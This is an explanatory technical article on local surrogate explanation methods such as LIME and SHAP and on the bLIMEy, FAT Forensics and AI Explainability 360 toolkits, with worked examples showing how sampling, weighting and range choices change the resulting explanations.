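# Toolkits that explain black-box models: bLIMEy, IBEX, AI Explainability 360 and their design choices

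## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain one prediction of a machine-learning model. Software runs the original model on many altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and fits the simple model to them. The simple model, often a handful of weights, is the explanation. For example, if a bank's model has refused a loan, the software varies the applicant's income, debts and other entries, records how the score changes, and might report that the debts lowered the score most.

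The technique needs only the original model's outputs, so it works on neural networks too large for anyone to follow and on commercial models whose owners keep the details secret. Its best-known form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers citing it by January 2025 (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025). Several later software frameworks break LIME into parts or place it alongside other methods. bLIMEy makes the parts replaceable, IBEX works from a user's request to an explanation, and AI Explainability 360, from IBM Research, gathers many kinds of explanation in one library. Their design choices mostly concern steps that LIME already contains.

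### Models, explainers and surrogates

A black box is a model that gives outputs on request but whose inner workings are unavailable or unused. A commercial spam filter that returns only a probability for each email is a black box. A network stored on the user's own disk is also a black box if the explanation method never reads its weights. An explainer is an algorithm or software object that produces explanations of a model, such as a function that takes the spam filter and one email and returns the words that most affected the probability. An explanation is post-hoc if a separate method produces it after the model has been trained, as with this list of words.

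Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced AI Explainability 360, defines a local explanation as one for a single prediction and a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model. For a spam filter, "this email went to spam because of the word *prize*" is a local explanation, and "the filter relies mostly on the sender's address" is a global one. Both can be true of the same filter, since a feature that matters a lot overall may not matter for a given email.

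A directly interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, needs no explainer because most people can understand it by reading it. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports such a model for predicting whether applicants would repay a home-equity credit line. It consists of two rules with three conditions each, and its accuracy was 72%, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe it. A local surrogate may look just as simple, but the decisions still come from the black box, and the surrogate can misdescribe them.

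A surrogate is a second model that approximates the first, and it need not be local. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early global one, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network over the whole range of inputs. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has few training examples left near the bottom of the tree. To avoid this, TREPAN generates artificial examples, drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, and has the network label them. It considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split, and the trees had at most 15 internal nodes. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data 71.0%.

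Those percentages measure accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the true labels. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. On the heart-disease test cases, TREPAN's tree gave the same class as the network 94.1% of the time. On a data set of DNA promoters, the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity 85.7%, so the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was meant to describe.

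A local surrogate is a simple model that has to match the black box only around one input. A tree of 15 nodes cannot match a large network on every input, but near a single input even a straight line may come close. The surrogate can't be used to draw conclusions about other inputs, so a lender would need a new one for each loan applicant.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what doctors know about flu. An explanation of this form, with a score for each input unit, is a feature attribution. LIME arrives at the scores in six steps:

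1. It recodes the input as an interpretable representation, meaning units that people understand, usually a vector of ones and zeros for present and absent. A text gets one unit per distinct word. An image gets one per superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. The input itself is a vector of all ones.
2. It switches units off at random to make altered copies. This is the sampling step.
3. It turns each vector back into a text or an image, runs the black box on it and records the output, normally the probability of one class.
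4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. It fits a sparse linear model, one that uses only a few of the units, to the weighted copies.
6. It reads off the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the unit's presence pushes the output up, and a negative one that it pushes the output down.

A local surrogate explanation can use different units from those the black box computes with. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses the words themselves.

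The mathematical statement of steps 4 and 5 is a minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain and $f$ is the black box. $G$ is the family of simple models under consideration, $g$ is one member of it, and $\xi(x)$ is the member that wins and becomes the explanation. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear models the error is a weighted sum of squares:

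$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_j)\,\bigl[f(z_j) - g(z'_j)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of altered copies. Copy $j$ goes into the black box as an ordinary text or image $z_j$, and into the surrogate as a vector of ones and zeros $z'_j$. An exponential kernel gives each copy $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z)$, which equals 1 for the original input $x$ and shrinks towards 0 as the distance $D(x,z)$ grows. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight shrinks. For $D$, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors) for text and Euclidean distance for images.

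LIME's penalty $\Omega$ sets a hard limit on complexity, since it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ units and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME first picks $K$ units with the Lasso, a regression method that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights of those units by least squares.

The released software fills in details that the formulas leave open. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) examined the default implementation for text. It first chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks which words to remove and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this 5,000 times. It also adds a constant term to the linear model, which the 2016 formula lacks. The weight of a copy depends only on how many distinct words are missing, so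 a copy of a review missing only "not" gets the same weight as one missing only "the", regardless of how the deletion affects the meaning.

The black box has to run once for every copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

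The most persuasive example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same header patterns, so accuracy on them could not have revealed the fault. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

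Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is a fair but easy test of the procedure, because a sparse linear surrogate suits models that use so few features far better than it suits a deep network. LIME cannot explain some behaviour at all. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no superpixel's presence or absence explains the label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

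### A two-word example

Suppose a black box gives a score of 0.9 to a text of two words, A and B. Each word can be either kept or removed, which gives only four combinations, so random sampling is unnecessary.

| Words kept | Black-box score | Equal weights | Weights by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

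The surrogate is $g(z') = w_0 + w_A z'_A + w_B z'_B$, where $z'_A$ and $z'_B$ are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. With equal weights, each coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

$$w_A = \tfrac{0.9 + 0.7}{2} - \tfrac{0.3 + 0.5}{2} = 0.40, \qquad w_B = \tfrac{0.9 + 0.3}{2} - \tfrac{0.7 + 0.5}{2} = 0.00$$

The surrogate gives word B a weight of zero, even though deleting B from the actual text lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7. B raises the score by 0.2 when word A is present and lowers it by 0.2 when A is absent. A linear surrogate has a single weight for B, and here the two effects cancel.

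The last column of the table uses the exponential kernel, with Euclidean distance between the vectors and a width of about 1.2. Each missing word halves the weight. The same calculation with weighted averages gives

$$w_A = \tfrac{0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{1.5} - \tfrac{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.5}{0.75} \approx 0.47$$

and, for B, about 0.07. Now B appears to help a little, because the rows nearest the full text, where B does help, count for more. LIME's default kernel for text is harsher on distant copies. By the formula in Mardaoui and Garreau, a copy with one of its two words missing has a weight of about 0.50 and an empty text about 0.0003. Counting each of the four rows once, that makes the coefficients 0.60 and 0.20.

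So the same black box and the same text give B a coefficient of 0.00, 0.07 or 0.20. None of these is a mistake, because each summarises the black box over a differently drawn neighbourhood. A reader who sees only the coefficients cannot tell which neighbourhood was used.

Smaller choices also change the explanation. Without the constant term $w_0$, the surrogate has to output 0 for the empty text, whose real score is 0.5, and the equal-weight coefficients become 0.67 and 0.27. If the complexity limit $K$ allows only one word, the explanation leaves out B under any of these weightings.

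### Fidelity and stability of a local surrogate

For a surrogate that outputs numbers, researchers usually measure fidelity with the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - g(z'_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

The sums run over the altered copies, and $\bar{f}$ is the black box's average output on them. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting that average. Negative values are also possible. In the two-word example, the equal-weight surrogate outputs 0.8 for both texts with A and 0.4 for both without, so it is off by 0.1 on every text. Its $R^2$ is 0.80, which is fairly high given that the surrogate gives B no weight.

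Stability is how little an explanation changes when the same explainer runs again on the same input. If one run on an email ranks "prize" first and the next ranks it ninth, the explainer is unstable on that email. The rankings vary because each run randomly chooses which copies of the email to test. A text of 30 distinct words has more than a billion combinations of present and absent words, and each run of LIME tries 5,000 of them.

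An explanation can be stable and still wrong about the model. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on neural networks trained on eight tabular data sets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between runs, where 1 means that the coefficients keep the same proportions every time. On a data set of Californian house prices, LIME with its usual linear surrogate gave nearly the same explanation on every run, with a stability of 0.999, but its $R^2$ of 0.297 shows that it missed most of what the network did near the input. A decision tree surrogate was equally stable and had an $R^2$ of 0.890.

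The choice of units affects both measures. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of scanned documents, first with superpixels from Quickshift, an algorithm designed for natural photographs, and then with boxes drawn around the printed text. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.93 with text boxes. $R^2$ rose from 0.39 to 0.56, which still leaves much of the classifier's behaviour unexplained. Knab and colleagues list five recurrent problems with LIME: fidelity, stability, poor locality, explanations that people find hard to read, and running time.

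### Shapley values

Several toolkits ship LIME beside SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP also gives each unit a score, but takes the definition of the score from cooperative game theory. Add the units to an empty input one at a time, note how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives, and average that change over every possible order of arrival:

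$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all units, $S$ is a set that does not contain $i$, $|S|$ is the number of units in it, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the units in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. In the two-word example, with deletion standing for "unknown", A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. B's changes are −0.2 and 0.2, which average to 0. These scores plus the empty text's 0.5 add up to 0.9, the score of the full text. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it together with two further conditions. LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. Its equal-weight surrogate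 has the same coefficients here but outputs 0.8 for the full text. SHAP is slow to compute because the number of sets doubles with every added unit, so practical versions approximate the scores. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different kernel, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on the full input and the empty one.

### What a toolkit adds to an algorithm

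In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) call the code released with LIME "monolithic". It implements one possible combination of a representation, a sampler and a surrogate, and changing the combination often means editing the source code. A toolkit instead gives programmers a common interface. AI Explainability 360 imitates the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, and groups its explainers into classes by what they require. LIME and SHAP share a class for explainers that generally need only a model's prediction function. A developer can build on that class to add a new algorithm of the same sort without changing the rest of the library.

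A toolkit also offers a choice of methods. AI Explainability 360 had eight algorithms in 2019 and ten in 2021, including LIME and SHAP. Captum, a library originally for models built in the PyTorch framework, supplies LIME, SHAP and methods that use a network's gradients, and now also covers large language models, according to *ICX360* (2025). The choice is useful because explainees, the people who receive explanations, want different things. Arya and colleagues give as examples a doctor who benefits from seeing similar patients and a rejected borrower who wants to know what to change. LIME's coefficients don't suit either particularly well.

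However, a common interface does not make the methods' outputs comparable. In the two-word example, replacing closeness-weighted LIME with SHAP changes the value for B from 0.07 to 0.00, though the black box is the same. *ExplainBench* (2025) criticises several widely used libraries for lacking a uniform way to compare methods or a consistent protocol for evaluating them.

The IBM team documented AI Explainability 360 with a glossary, a guide to choosing a method, and tutorials on lending, health care and personnel data. *ExplainBench* nevertheless names complex configuration and limited documentation as barriers to adopting the toolkit.

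The last addition is a display. For text, LIME highlights the influential words in the document and draws a bar for each of the largest coefficients. AI Explainability 360's web demonstration gives three kinds of user of the same loan model a different explanation each. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that software can estimate a surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled copies and show users the estimate. If the display omits it, the coloured bars look equally reliable whether the surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.3 or 0.9.

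## Splitting an explainer into replaceable parts

Sokol and colleagues argue in the bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself") paper that LIME is only one of a large family of surrogate explainers, and that people often mistake it for the whole family. LIME's released software made this mistake easy, because users could get an explanation without learning that anyone had chosen a sampler or a surrogate.

The complaint applies more to the software than to the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues called their sparse linear explainer "a concrete instance of this general framework", and their formula leaves open the family of simple models, the error measure, the kernel and the penalty. But they gave only one procedure for drawing the altered copies. bLIMEy lets users choose the sampler too. It also treats recoding the input as a separate part, which extends a two-part scheme by Clement Henin and Daniel Le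 Métayer that separates sampling from explanation generation.

According to Sokol and colleagues, overlooking these choices had already undermined one attempt to repair LIME. In 2018, Thibault Laugel and co-workers replaced LIME's sampler for tabular data with a more local one. But they compared it with standard LIME run without its usual recoding of numbers into ranges, so the comparison doesn't show how the new sampler would do against LIME as people normally run it.

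### The three modules

bLIMEy defines each module by its job, so that any algorithm that does the job can fill the slot.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out | LIME's choice for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation | An input in its original form | A vector of ones and zeros and, where needed, a way back to the original form | One unit per distinct word |
| Data sampling | The input to explain, in either form, and the black box | Altered copies with the black box's output for each | Random deletion of words |
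| Explanation generation | The copies and the outputs | A fitted simple model and the explanation read from it | A weighted sparse linear model |

Explanation generation includes weighting the copies by closeness and selecting a few units. The representation is required for text and images but optional for tables, because a column such as "income" already means something to a reader.

### How one choice limits the others

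The modules can run in two orders. With $x$ for the input, $z_j$ for a copy in its original form, $z'_j$ for the same copy as a vector and $f$ for the black box, they are:

$$\text{recode first:}\quad x \to x' \to z'_j \to z_j \to f(z_j)$$

$$\text{sample first:}\quad x \to z_j \to f(z_j), \qquad z_j \to z'_j$$

Either way, the surrogate learns to predict $f(z_j)$ from $z'_j$.

Text and images have to follow the first order. Randomly changing single characters or pixels would produce gibberish or noise, so the sampler has to work on words or superpixels, and the software has to turn each vector back into a text or an image. The representation therefore has to work in both directions, with exactly one text or image for each vector, because otherwise converting vectors back adds more randomness.

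With tabular data, the software can recode values into ranges either before or after it generates altered copies. Suppose a lender's model has refused an applicant who earns 32,000, and the representation divides income into under 20,000, 20,000 to 40,000, and over 40,000. If the software recodes first, each copy specifies only a range, such as "over 40,000", but the black box needs a number. LIME picks a random number within the range, and Sokol and colleagues trace some of the instability of its explanations to this step.

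If the software samples first, it draws complete applicants with incomes of, say, 35,000 and 52,000, runs the black box on them, and only then notes which range each income falls in. It never has to convert a range back into an income, but the sampler has more to do. In the recode-first order, the vectors keep the explanation local because LIME reduces each one to whether the copy shares the applicant's own range. A sampler that works on raw incomes has to keep its samples close to the applicant without that help, while still reaching inputs on which the black box behaves differently. If the model refuses everyone who earns under 60,000 and the sampler never goes above 45,000, income appears to make no difference.

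The coefficients of a linear surrogate are comparable only if all its inputs share a scale. A binary representation gives them one, but a user who skips it has to rescale features such as age and income first. A decision tree surrogate needs no rescaling. It also finds its own cut-off points, such as an income of 41,500, so it can supply the units of explanation that a separate representation would otherwise provide.

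Sokol and colleagues describe the modules as "algorithmically independent" but also warn that each choice may restrict the others. Both statements hold if independence refers to the code. A programmer can swap the sampler without rewriting the surrogate, but the new combination may not produce a meaningful explanation.

### Two other ways to divide the work

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) wanted one description for every method that explains a model through its outputs alone. In their scheme, sampling selects rows of data, intervention changes some of the values, prediction runs the model, and aggregation combines the outputs. The scheme inspired the R package iml.

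The scheme also covers methods that fall outside bLIMEy because they have no surrogate. To draw a partial dependence curve, for example, an analyst takes 100 loan applicants, sets everyone's income to 30,000, runs the model and averages the 100 scores, then repeats this for other incomes. Without the averaging, the same calculation gives a separate curve for each applicant, so the scheme also shows how a global explanation relates to local ones. Permutation importance fits as well. The analyst shuffles the income column and measures how much the model's error grows. This requires the true outcomes, which a surrogate explainer doesn't need.

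Scholbeck and colleagues count fitting LIME's surrogate as aggregation because they see training as condensing data into a function. This stretches the meaning of "aggregation" but simplifies some comparisons. In the two-word example, LIME and Shapley values use the same four texts and scores, and differ only in aggregation. However, the scheme has no stage for recoding an input into words or superpixels. The paper also describes LIME as varying one feature while the others stay constant, whereas LIME switches off random groups of units.

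Knab and colleagues instead set out to sort 48 published techniques in the LIME family. They record which of the five recurrent problems each technique addresses and which of four steps it changes: feature generation, sample generation, feature attribution or explanation representation. The last step determines the form in which people receive the result. bLIMEy has no module for that step, so it doesn't cover what is new about audioLIME, which gives explanations that people can listen to.

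| What LIME does | bLIMEy | Scholbeck and colleagues | Knab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recodes the input | Interpretable representation | No stage | Feature generation |
| Makes altered copies | Data sampling | Sampling and intervention | Sample generation |
| Runs the black box | Data sampling | Prediction | No separate step |
| Weights the copies and fits the surrogate | Explanation generation | Aggregation | Feature attribution |
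| Displays the result | No module | No stage | Explanation representation |

More than 20 of the 48 techniques change a single step, which supports the view that LIME's parts can be replaced one at a time. The classification is less useful to someone building an explainer, because a tick in the table shows that a step was changed but not what the new part needs from the others. Laugel's method has a tick for sample generation only, although the published comparison also depended on the representation. The four steps also come in a fixed order, with features before samples, so the scheme can't represent the sample-first route for tables. Of the three schemes, only bLIMEy's specifies what each part must receive and produce, which a programmer needs to know before replacing it.

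### Building an explainer in FAT Forensics

The bLIMEy modules are available in FAT Forensics, a Python package for examining the fairness, accountability and transparency of predictive models. Researchers at the University of Bristol developed it with funding from the company Thales. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019, revised 2022), in *FAT Forensics*, explain that the black box can be any Python object with functions for fitting and predicting, including a wrapper around a model on someone else's server. To explain the refused loan, a programmer could proceed as follows:

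1. Give a sampler the lender's past applications and ask it for a few hundred artificial ones near the applicant. One option is mixup, which blends existing records.
2. Run the black box on them and keep the probability of refusal.
3. Divide each numerical column into quartiles, and mark whether each artificial applicant falls in the same quartile as the real one.
4. Convert distances from the real applicant into weights with an exponential kernel.
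5. Select a few columns with the Lasso, fit a linear model and read off its coefficients.

A programmer who prefers rules to coefficients can skip step 3 and fit a decision tree in step 5. FAT Forensics' *API Reference (0.1.2)* lists six samplers for tables but only one way to divide numbers into ranges, by quartile, so anyone who wants different ranges has to write that part. The package also has three ready-made explainers: equivalents of LIME for tables and for images, and a tree-based explainer for tables. For text, it offers a guide to building one.

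The first release of FAT Forensics wrapped the original LIME code, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities. Version 0.0.2 added a LIME built from the package's own parts, and version 0.1.0 removed the wrapper. Sokol and colleagues point out that LIME's known problems also affect Microsoft's Interpret and Oracle's Skater, two libraries that wrap it. They still expected FAT Forensics to wrap other well-engineered packages to avoid rewriting them. Rebuilding has risks too, as version 0.1.0 also corrected how the rebuilt LIME selected features, and version 0.1.2 fixed an error in counting image segments.

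The package has a 3-Clause BSD licence, which permits commercial use, but its development has nearly stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded in August 2026 that the latest release, 0.1.2, was almost four years old. The project had no commits in the preceding year and 91 downloads in the preceding month. The service also logged a push to the repository in April 2026, possibly by the bot that opened the year's only pull request. The three Bristol researchers had coined the word "paperware" for code that serves mainly to get a paper published and that its authors often abandon afterwards, and they designed FAT Forensics to outlast its papers. A company that adopts it now will probably have to maintain it itself.

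### The "no free lunch" argument

Sokol and colleagues justify custom explainers by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which in their summary means that no single solution beats all others in every case. They conclude that users who adapt the modules to their problem can get the best explanation that surrogate explainers can offer.

The theorem gives this conclusion little support. In its usual form for machine learning, it concerns the average over every possible problem, weighted equally. The models that banks and hospitals use represent a tiny, unusual fraction of those problems, and one default explainer could still be best for nearly all of them. The theorem also applies to any fixed rule for choosing modules, so a rule such as "use a tree for tables" does no better on that average than always using LIME. Customisation helps only if the user knows something about the problem or can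 test the candidates on it.

A simpler argument does work. Let $E$ be the set of explainers that the modules can form, and let $Q(e, x)$ be the quality of explainer $e$ on input $x$, by whatever measure the user prefers. Since LIME belongs to $E$,

$$\max_{e \in E} Q(e, x) \;\ge\; Q(e_{\text{LIME}}, x)$$

The best member of the family is at least as good as LIME on every input, which follows without a theorem about averages. But the user may pick an explainer that is worse than LIME, and they need a measure $Q$ to pick well. Sokol and colleagues list three objectives for future measures: how well the surrogate follows the nearest boundary between classes, how well it imitates the black box locally, and how faithful it is overall. These objectives compete, so an explainer that is best on one may be poor on another.

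A user can at least test the candidates' fidelity by drawing fresh copies, running the black box on them and computing each surrogate's $R^2$. The gains can be large, as when a tree replaced the linear surrogate on the Californian house prices. The bLIMEy paper itself gives more limited evidence. It compares samplers around one flower in a plot of two measurements, and surrogates at one "carefully selected" point of an artificial data set with two features. The plots show that the choice of part matters, but not that users would choose well with 30 features, when they can't look at a plot to see which surrogate follows the boundary.

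### What custom assembly costs

*What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on teaching people to build explainers, describes surrogate methods as "diagnostic tools that only become explainers" once people understand their properties and know how to interpret the output. The course requires only basic Python at the start. By the end, students should be able to match the parts to the needs of a particular system, tune them, evaluate them separately and together, and interpret the explanations in light of the limitations they find. A loan officer is unlikely to do all that, so in practice a specialist would build the explainer and the loan officer would rely on the specialist's choices, much as LIME's users rely on those of its developers. The specialist, however, can adapt the choices to the lender's data.

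Custom builds are also hard to compare. For tabular data, the course materials cover two representations, two samplers and two surrogates, which already combine into eight explainers. If a lender uses one and an auditor another, they may disagree about why the model refused an applicant, even if neither has made a mistake. A lender could also try all eight and publish the explanation that looks best.

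A widely used default avoids part of this problem, because everyone can run it and compare results. In research on LIME, shared code affects which variants are compared. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the techniques they surveyed, and many papers compared a new variant only with standard LIME. Papers that included other variants often chose S-LIME or BayLIME, which have public code.

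Within a single project, though, modules make comparison easier, since a researcher can replace only the sampler and attribute the difference to it. Comparing explanations across projects requires a full record of each build: the representation, the sampler, the number of copies, the kernel width, the surrogate and the random seed. FAT Forensics includes a function for setting the seed.

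## Data representation: the units an explanation is written in

An interpretable representation recodes an input into units that people understand, and these units limit what an explanation can contain. If a dog in a photograph is a single unit, no choice of sampler or surrogate can show that the classifier relied on the dog's ears.

To turn a vector of ones and zeros back into a text or an image, the software also needs the original input. In their survey, Knab and colleagues write this step as

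$$z = h(x, z')$$

where $x$ is the original, $z'$ is the vector and $z$ is the altered copy. For the email "claim your prize", the vector (1, 0, 1) gives "claim prize". For another email it gives something else, so the software has to remember the original words and their order.

### Words, segments and ranges

| Data | Unit | 1 means | 0 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One distinct word | The word stays | The software deletes the word |
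| Image | One segment (superpixel) | The original pixels stay | A patch of plain colour hides them |
| Table | One column's range or category | The copy shares the original's range or category | The copy has any other range or category |

The simplest software splits a text at spaces and ignores word order. Developers can refine the units by joining neighbouring words, so that "not good" is one unit, or by treating "refund" and "refunded" as the same word. Some versions replace a removed word with a placeholder such as "UNK" instead of closing the gap.

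For images, LIME by default uses Quickshift, which groups pixels close in both colour and position into segments. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that it produced about 60 segments per image on average. A vision model needs a value for every pixel, so instead of deleting a segment, LIME fills it with its average colour.

In a table, a category such as "self-employed" can serve as a unit as it stands, but numbers are harder to use. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) gives the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If the unit were "exactly 70 g", 0 g and 100 g would both count as "absent". A range such as "high sugar content" is closer to how people think, so LIME divides each numerical column into ranges.

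### From a range back to a number

In the bLIMEy paper, Sokol and colleagues require a one-to-one mapping between the data and its interpretable representation, so that each vector in that representation corresponds to a single version of the input. Words meet this requirement, and image segments generally do too. Ranges of a numeric feature such as income don't, because many incomes fall in the same range.

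LIME therefore has to make up an income for each copy of a loan applicant. If the copy needs a different income range, LIME first picks one at random. It then draws an income from a normal distribution fitted to the training data in that range and clipped at the range's ends. It does the same when the copy keeps the applicant's own range. If that range is 20,000 to 40,000, a copy of someone who earns 32,000 may earn 23,000 with every unit still switched on.

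This randomness adds to the random choice of which units to switch off, so two runs could test the same vectors and still get different scores from the black box.

### What question the coefficients answer

Sokol and colleagues work through a case with two numerical columns. The ranges for $x_1$ are below 2, from 2 to 7, and above 7. The ranges for $x_2$ are below 0, and 0 or more. With one position for each range, the point (4, 2) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). LIME then drops the three positions where this point has a zero. Two units survive: "$x_1$ is between 2 and 7" and "$x_2$ is at least 0". Every sampled point gets a 1 for each of these ranges that it shares with (4, 2), and a 0 otherwise. A few sampled points show the effect:

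| Point | All five positions | The two surviving units |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), the point to explain | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (6, 9) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (8, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (5, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first coefficient therefore shows whether having $x_1$ between 2 and 7 raises or lowers the score, compared with having it anywhere else. It doesn't show what would happen if $x_1$ rose from 4 to 5. It also doesn't distinguish moving below the range from moving above it, because (1, 3) and (8, 3) have the same vector.

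When the two sides of the range are merged, the sign of the coefficient can depend on how many samples fall on each side, even if the black box and the explained point stay the same. Suppose the black box ignores $x_2$ and gives a score of 0.8 when $x_1$ is between 2 and 7, 0.2 when it is lower and 1.0 when it is higher. If the samples outside the range fall equally on both sides, their average score is 0.6, and with equal weights the coefficient is $0.8 - 0.6 = +0.2$. If nine in ten of them fall on the high side, the average is 0.92 and the coefficient is $-0.12$.

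Sokol and Flach showed that the coefficients of a least-squares surrogate with two such units depend only on how many samples fall into each combination of ones and zeros and on the black box's average outputs there. Someone who controls the sample can therefore steer the explanation without changing the black box. The result also means that cutting a column into more than three ranges may not help, because the vector records only whether a value is inside the explained point's range. The other cuts can still affect the explanation indirectly if LIME uses them to decide which values to draw.

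Sokol and Flach add that samples outside both ranges can affect only the surrogate's constant term. This is wrong for a surrogate with a constant term, because these samples can also change its other coefficients. In the two-word example, the empty text is such a sample, and lowering its score from 0.5 to 0.1 raises word A's coefficient from 0.40 to 0.60 when all samples are weighted equally.

### Where to cut the ranges

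LIME normally cuts a column at its quartiles, so that each range holds a quarter of the training data. Quartiles depend on who is in the data and not on the black box, which may have thresholds elsewhere. Suppose a lender's quartile cuts for income are 24,000, 36,000 and 52,000, and the model refuses everyone below 44,000 and looks at nothing else. It refuses an applicant who earns 40,000. Half of the samples in this applicant's range, 36,000 to 52,000, are refusals if they spread evenly. Of the three other ranges, the model always refuses in two and never in the third, so about two thirds of the samples there are refusals. The coefficient is

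$$0.50 - 0.67 = -0.17$$

The explanation would present the applicant's income as evidence against refusal, even though income alone caused the refusal. With a single cut at 44,000, the coefficient would be +1.

Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with ranges learnt by a decision tree, which chooses its cuts by looking at the labels. They used two classification data sets, on wine and breast cancer, and two regression data sets, on Boston house prices and diabetes. The cuts divide the data into cells, and a good set of cuts puts similar cases in the same cell. For classification they measured each cell's Gini impurity,

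$$\mathcal{L}(H) = \sum_{c} p_c\,(1 - p_c)$$

where $p_c$ is the share of cases in cell $H$ that belong to class $c$. A cell with nine refusals and one acceptance scores 0.18, and an evenly mixed cell scores 0.50. For regression they used the variance within the cell. They then averaged over cells, weighting each by its number of cases.

The trees needed far fewer cells than the quartile cuts. On the house prices, the quartile cuts produced 441 occupied cells, and a tree with 80 did better. On diabetes, the quartile cuts produced 428 and the tree 224. When Sokol and Flach learnt separate cuts for the neighbourhood of each case, the quartile cuts produced 337 cells and the trees 64 on house prices, compared with 245 and 112 on diabetes.

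The comparison favours trees, because a tree chooses its cuts to make cells uniform, and Sokol and Flach measured uniformity on the same data they had used to fit the tree. They also used the true labels instead of a black box's outputs. Quartiles still look very wasteful, because they split the Boston data set's 506 rows into 441 cells, many of which must have held a single row. Sokol and Flach knew of no explainer, apart from tree surrogates, that used the black box's predictions to choose its ranges.

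Ranges fitted to the black box's behaviour can be hard to interpret. An income boundary at 43,870 may be faithful to the model but mean less to a loan officer than a tax band. Learning separate boundaries for each applicant also makes it harder to compare two refusals.

### Words or sentences

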